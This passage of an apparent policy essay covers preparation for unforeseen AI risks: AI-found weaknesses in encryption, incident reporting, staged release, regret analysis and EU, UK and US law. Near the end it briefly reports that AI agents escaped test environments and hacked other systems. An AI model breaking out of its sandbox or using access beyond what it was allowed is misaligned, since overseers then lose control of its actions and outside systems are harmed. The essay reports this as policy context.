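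The same comparison would work for AI. If the NCSC's advice prevents attacks, organisations that follow it should suffer fewer break-ins than similar organisations that don't, even though attackers target both. This fits the agency's statement of 24 November that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The statement also suggests that the earlier warnings had not prevented these attacks, since the victims had presumably left gaps.

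On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC issued another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article by the British security firm fromIT, the NCSC now considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That would include any analyses that organisations based on the NCSC's own 2025 assessment.

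The NCSC could make its next audit easier by giving two probabilities for the 2028 ransomware attack, one if the planned defences arrive on time and one if they do not. The auditors would score only the probability whose condition was met, and ministers could see from the difference between the two how much the agency expects the spending on defences to reduce the risk.

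## Preparing for risks that nobody has named

An auditor can score the NCSC only on dangers it wrote down. For other dangers, governments need measures that work without a forecast because they help against many kinds of harm or make surprises easier to notice. In late 2026, AI companies revealed that their models had found unexpected weaknesses in encryption. The response to this news shows how far such preparation can help.

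### The encryption findings

Much of the encryption that protects websites and payments uses RSA or elliptic curves. Both depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a machine, but governments have planned for years to switch to *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 2026) gives quantum computers as the reason to hurry. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the most important federal systems must switch by 2030 or 2031, depending on what they use encryption for, and the rest by 2035.

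On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack, found by an unreleased model, on one family of the replacement methods. These methods use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack needs a quantum computer, but its cost grows surprisingly slowly as the lattice gets bigger. A simplified comparison for a lattice of size n is between a cost of 2^n and one of n^(log₂ n). If n doubles from 256 to 512, then:

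2^n grows by a factor of 2^256, but n^(log₂ n) grows by only 2^17

The attack is useless in practice for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards. The standards also gain strength by adding components of a fixed size rather than by increasing n. The group nevertheless expects the attack to improve.

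Much less is public about the other findings, which caused more alarm. On 2 December, the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

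Nobody has officially named the affected cryptographic methods. Soghoian (2026) collects the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but cryptographers use that word for any method that takes less work to crack than it should, even if the work is still impractical.

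### How well the response worked

Anthropic gave its results on the lattice attack to several members of the expert panel on 16 November, and the panel published its assessment two weeks later, the same day the results came out. The US standards agency, NIST, announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Officials had two informed opinions within three days of publication, largely because Anthropic had shared the work early.

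The public still has no technical assessment of the unpublished findings. NIST's statement of confidence covers only the research "reported by Anthropic", which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice papers. Meanwhile, bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price.

The existing migration plan helped a great deal. The weaknesses probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography was going to replace (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Replacement standards were ready, federal agencies already had instructions to submit migration plans, and in October NIST had published a report on which standards to retire (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). Officials only had to bring dates forward. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration from "several years out" to the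 first half of 2027.

Planners had expected somebody to break the old encryption one day, so this was not quite an unknown unknown. They were wrong about how it would happen, but their plan still worked because it covered a failure of the encryption, and it did not matter much whether a quantum computer or an AI model caused that failure.

Luck also played some part, because the migration would have moved everyone onto the weaker system if the model had found a practical attack on structured lattices. The expert panel therefore recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers quickly replace any one of them. Being able to swap methods quickly prepares a government for many surprises, not only the one that a move from RSA to lattices addresses.

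Soghoian warns that a rushed migration is far more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems down. NIST is nevertheless considering a faster timetable for the move to post-quantum cryptography (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*).

### Six measures that need no forecast

Early access to models gives testers time to find a danger before criminals can use it, as the encryption findings show. Since a fixed set of questions is unlikely to reveal a new kind of danger, a testing agency should reserve some of its testing time, perhaps a fifth, for exploring models without having to produce a score. It should also keep its test records so that when somebody thinks of a new danger, staff can search the records of past models for signs of it.

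Incident reporting helps officials connect cases that look isolated. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, set up in 1964 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, lets doctors report a suspected side effect without proving that a drug caused it. A form for AI incidents should similarly ask what harm occurred and leave space to describe it. If it offers only boxes for cyber, biology and fraud, people will file a new kind of incident under one of them, as the drivers in Fischhoff's experiment may have done with ignition faults.

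The share of victims who report also matters a lot. Suppose a new kind of AI-assisted fraud hits 20 hospitals and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The central office needs at least two reports to notice a pattern, and the chance that it gets them is:

1 − 0.9^20 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 ≈ 61%

If each hospital has a 30% chance of reporting, the figure is 99%. Making reports confidential and easy to file may therefore help more than better software for analysing them.

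Protecting whistleblowers helps governments learn what companies choose not to report. Most protections apply to employees who expose law-breaking, but a danger that nobody has named may not break any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects some safety staff who report a serious danger to the public, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". The law limits that term to help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful oversight, and loss of control. An employee who discovers something else may have no protection under that clause. A better law would protect anyone who reports a reasonable belief that a model could cause serious harm of any kind.

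Spare response capacity means people, money and legal authority that nobody has committed to a particular threat. Finance ministries tend to see it as waste, but a team that is always busy can't respond quickly. For a simple model with one team and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait before work starts is:

wait = average time per job × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of time the team is busy. If jobs take a day on average, a new job waits an average of one day when the team is busy half the time, and 19 days when it is busy 95% of the time. A real team would put an emergency first, but then its other work would have to wait. The skills also need to be general. Network engineers, doctors and people who can write emergency contracts are useful in many crises, unlike a stockpile of one vaccine.

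Staged release limits how many people an unforeseen problem can hurt. The developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The group has to be big enough for a problem to appear. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, while a trial with 300,000 has a 95% chance. Some harms will not appear in any trial, because they take years to develop or arise only when nearly everybody uses the same model.

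A release also has to be reversible, and the release of an open-weight model is not. Even a model that its developer runs itself can be hard to withdraw once people depend on it. A hospital that has replaced its schedulers with an AI model cannot easily switch it off, so it should practise working without the model for a day.

Lastly, a government can set thresholds that trigger a review. A threshold for virology scores doesn't help with an unnamed danger, but a more general one might. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of what the model can do. A government could also review a model when its test results are surprising. Suppose a panel gives 90% ranges for ten test scores, as in the stricter version of the Bletchley claim. If the ranges are well judged and the results are independent, three or more scores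 will fall outside their ranges by chance only about 7% of the time. Three misses would be a good reason to examine the model closely, but not yet to ban it.

### What to do when the list of futures is incomplete

These measures cost money, and a government also has to compare them with stricter ones. If officials cannot agree on probabilities, they can compare options by *regret*, which is how much worse an option would turn out in a given future than the best option for that future. A common rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

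The numbers below are made up. They include the cost of the policy and the harm that still occurs, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Build response capacity | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| License strictly | 35 (35) | 25 (5) | 30 (0) | 35 |

If progress is fast, for example, strict licensing is the best option, with a loss of 30. Waiting has a loss of 100, so its regret is 70. Building capacity is easily the best choice overall by this measure, because its regret is never more than 20.

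Suppose somebody thinks of a fourth future, in which a new kind of harm spreads too quickly for response teams to help. Waiting costs 60. Building capacity costs 70, because the government suffers the same harm and has also spent 10 on the teams. Strict licensing prevents the harm and costs 20.

| Option | Cost in the fourth future | Regret there | Largest regret over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
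| Wait | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Build response capacity | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| License strictly | 20 | 0 | 35 |

Licensing now wins, even though the first three futures are unchanged. A different fourth future could instead have widened capacity's original lead. If the danger came from a model that regulators had already licensed, and the costs were 80, 30 and 90, the largest regrets would be 70, 20 and 60.

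Assigning probabilities to the futures does not remove the problem. If the first three are equally likely, capacity has the lowest average cost, about 27 compared with 30 for licensing. But a 6% chance of the original fourth future would make the two average costs equal, and few officials could honestly say that the chance of something they have not thought of is below 6%.

The table is still useful if officials treat it as a way to find weak points. For each option, they can ask what would have to happen for it to be the worst choice, and add any plausible answer as a new column. They can also look for options that cover each other's weaknesses. For instance, response teams combined with a legal power to halt a release for 30 days would do better in the fourth future than response teams alone. The GO-Science scenarios are sensible columns to start with, but officials should add some of their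 own.

### Acting too early and acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and firms depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Encryption is a good example. The weaknesses "have always existed", as Anthropic put it, but they were much harder to act on once the whole internet used the affected methods.

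The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is similar to the Collingridge dilemma but puts more emphasis on speed. A government facing the Collingridge dilemma can expect better evidence later, but with frontier AI that evidence may be about a model that few people still use. The biology trial, for example, reported its results after better models had come out.

Neither dilemma proves that governments should act early, because precaution has downsides too. In the regret table, strict licensing has a regret of 35 if progress is slow. In practice, that might mean that patients wait longer for a useful medical model, or that small firms leave the market to the largest developers because they cannot afford the paperwork. False alarms also reduce trust, as the BioWatch detectors showed.

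Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research as a precaution after the encryption findings. They did so at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agency is also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at important findings. These would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of encryption and eventually failed.

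The case for a pause is that a stolen or leaked attack could do enormous damage before most systems have switched to replacements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that such decisions belong to the government. But a pause also stops the work that finds weaknesses for defenders to fix. The expert panel wants companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, so that engineers know which replacements to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI add that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

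A short pause seems reasonable while the most important systems switch over, but an indefinite one does not. If foreign developers are months behind, secrecy helps less every month, and the harm from not checking the new standards grows. The NSA is also an awkward choice to receive every finding first, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and may want to keep a weakness for its own use. A pause with an end date and a civilian reviewer, such as NIST, would reduce both problems.

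Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This makes more sense than a general rule to act early or late, because measures differ in how hard they are to undo. A government can cancel an incident-reporting scheme in a year if it proves useless, but it cannot take back the weights of a released model, and it would struggle to reopen a field of research after the researchers had left.

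### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the broader case for preparing society instead of trying to predict AI. Their position lies between defending the status quo and expecting superintelligence to remake society. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want governments to reform institutions.

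General preparation works well for unnamed risks. A hospital with tested backups and staff who can work on paper will cope better with ransomware, a failed software update or something nobody has thought of. The NCSC's finding that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks also supports general preparation, because most of that practice is older than frontier AI.

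The encryption case also fits the growing gap they describe between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can verify the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks. Mathematics is in the first group, so they would expect surprises there first.

Organisations that change slowly are also slow to improve their defences. Federal agencies had until 2035 to finish replacing their encryption, while an attacker with a working method of breaking it would need only a small team and a model. Slow organisational change may delay the benefits of AI and many of its harms, but it gives little protection against an attacker who doesn't need an organisation's cooperation, so governments can't treat slow adoption as extra time to prepare.

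Resilience also helps less when the first failure is irreversible. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but not the secrecy of messages that an adversary has already copied and will later decrypt. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Governments still need tests and controls before release for dangers like that. Kapoor and his colleagues are best read as arguing that governments have spent too little on resilience, not that it can replace everything else.

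### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A scientific panel can also alert the Commission if it suspects that a model poses an EU-wide risk.

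The EU's code of practice, which developers of frontier models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is unusual because it deals directly with unlisted risks. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model could create, and their tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, so a company can report an incident on time without understanding its cause. They range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to someone's health.

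The duty to look for unlisted risks is hard to enforce, because a company that finds nothing may have searched carefully or hardly at all. The Commission could ask each developer how many hours it spent on open-ended testing, who did the work and what they tried. The answers would be much like the record of failed attacks that the cryptographers want.

The law may also fail to cover models before their release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption exempts such testing from the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law might not cover the work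 that revealed the encryption weaknesses either, because that work also involved unreleased models.

Britain has AISI's expertise but not the EU's powers. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models by law, but the law remains a proposal. It could add the most by giving AISI a right to test models before release and by requiring developers to report unexpected capabilities, including those that fit no existing category.

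In the United States, the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI futures steering committee by 1 April. The committee must propose policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including AGI, and study where the technology and America's adversaries are heading. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

The committee is useful because its remit explicitly covers systems that nobody has built yet, but it focuses on defence, so it is unlikely to notice a danger to hospitals or banks. The law also ends the committee on 31 December 2027, 21 months after the deadline for creating it. Congress would do better to make it permanent and set up a similar one in a civilian department.
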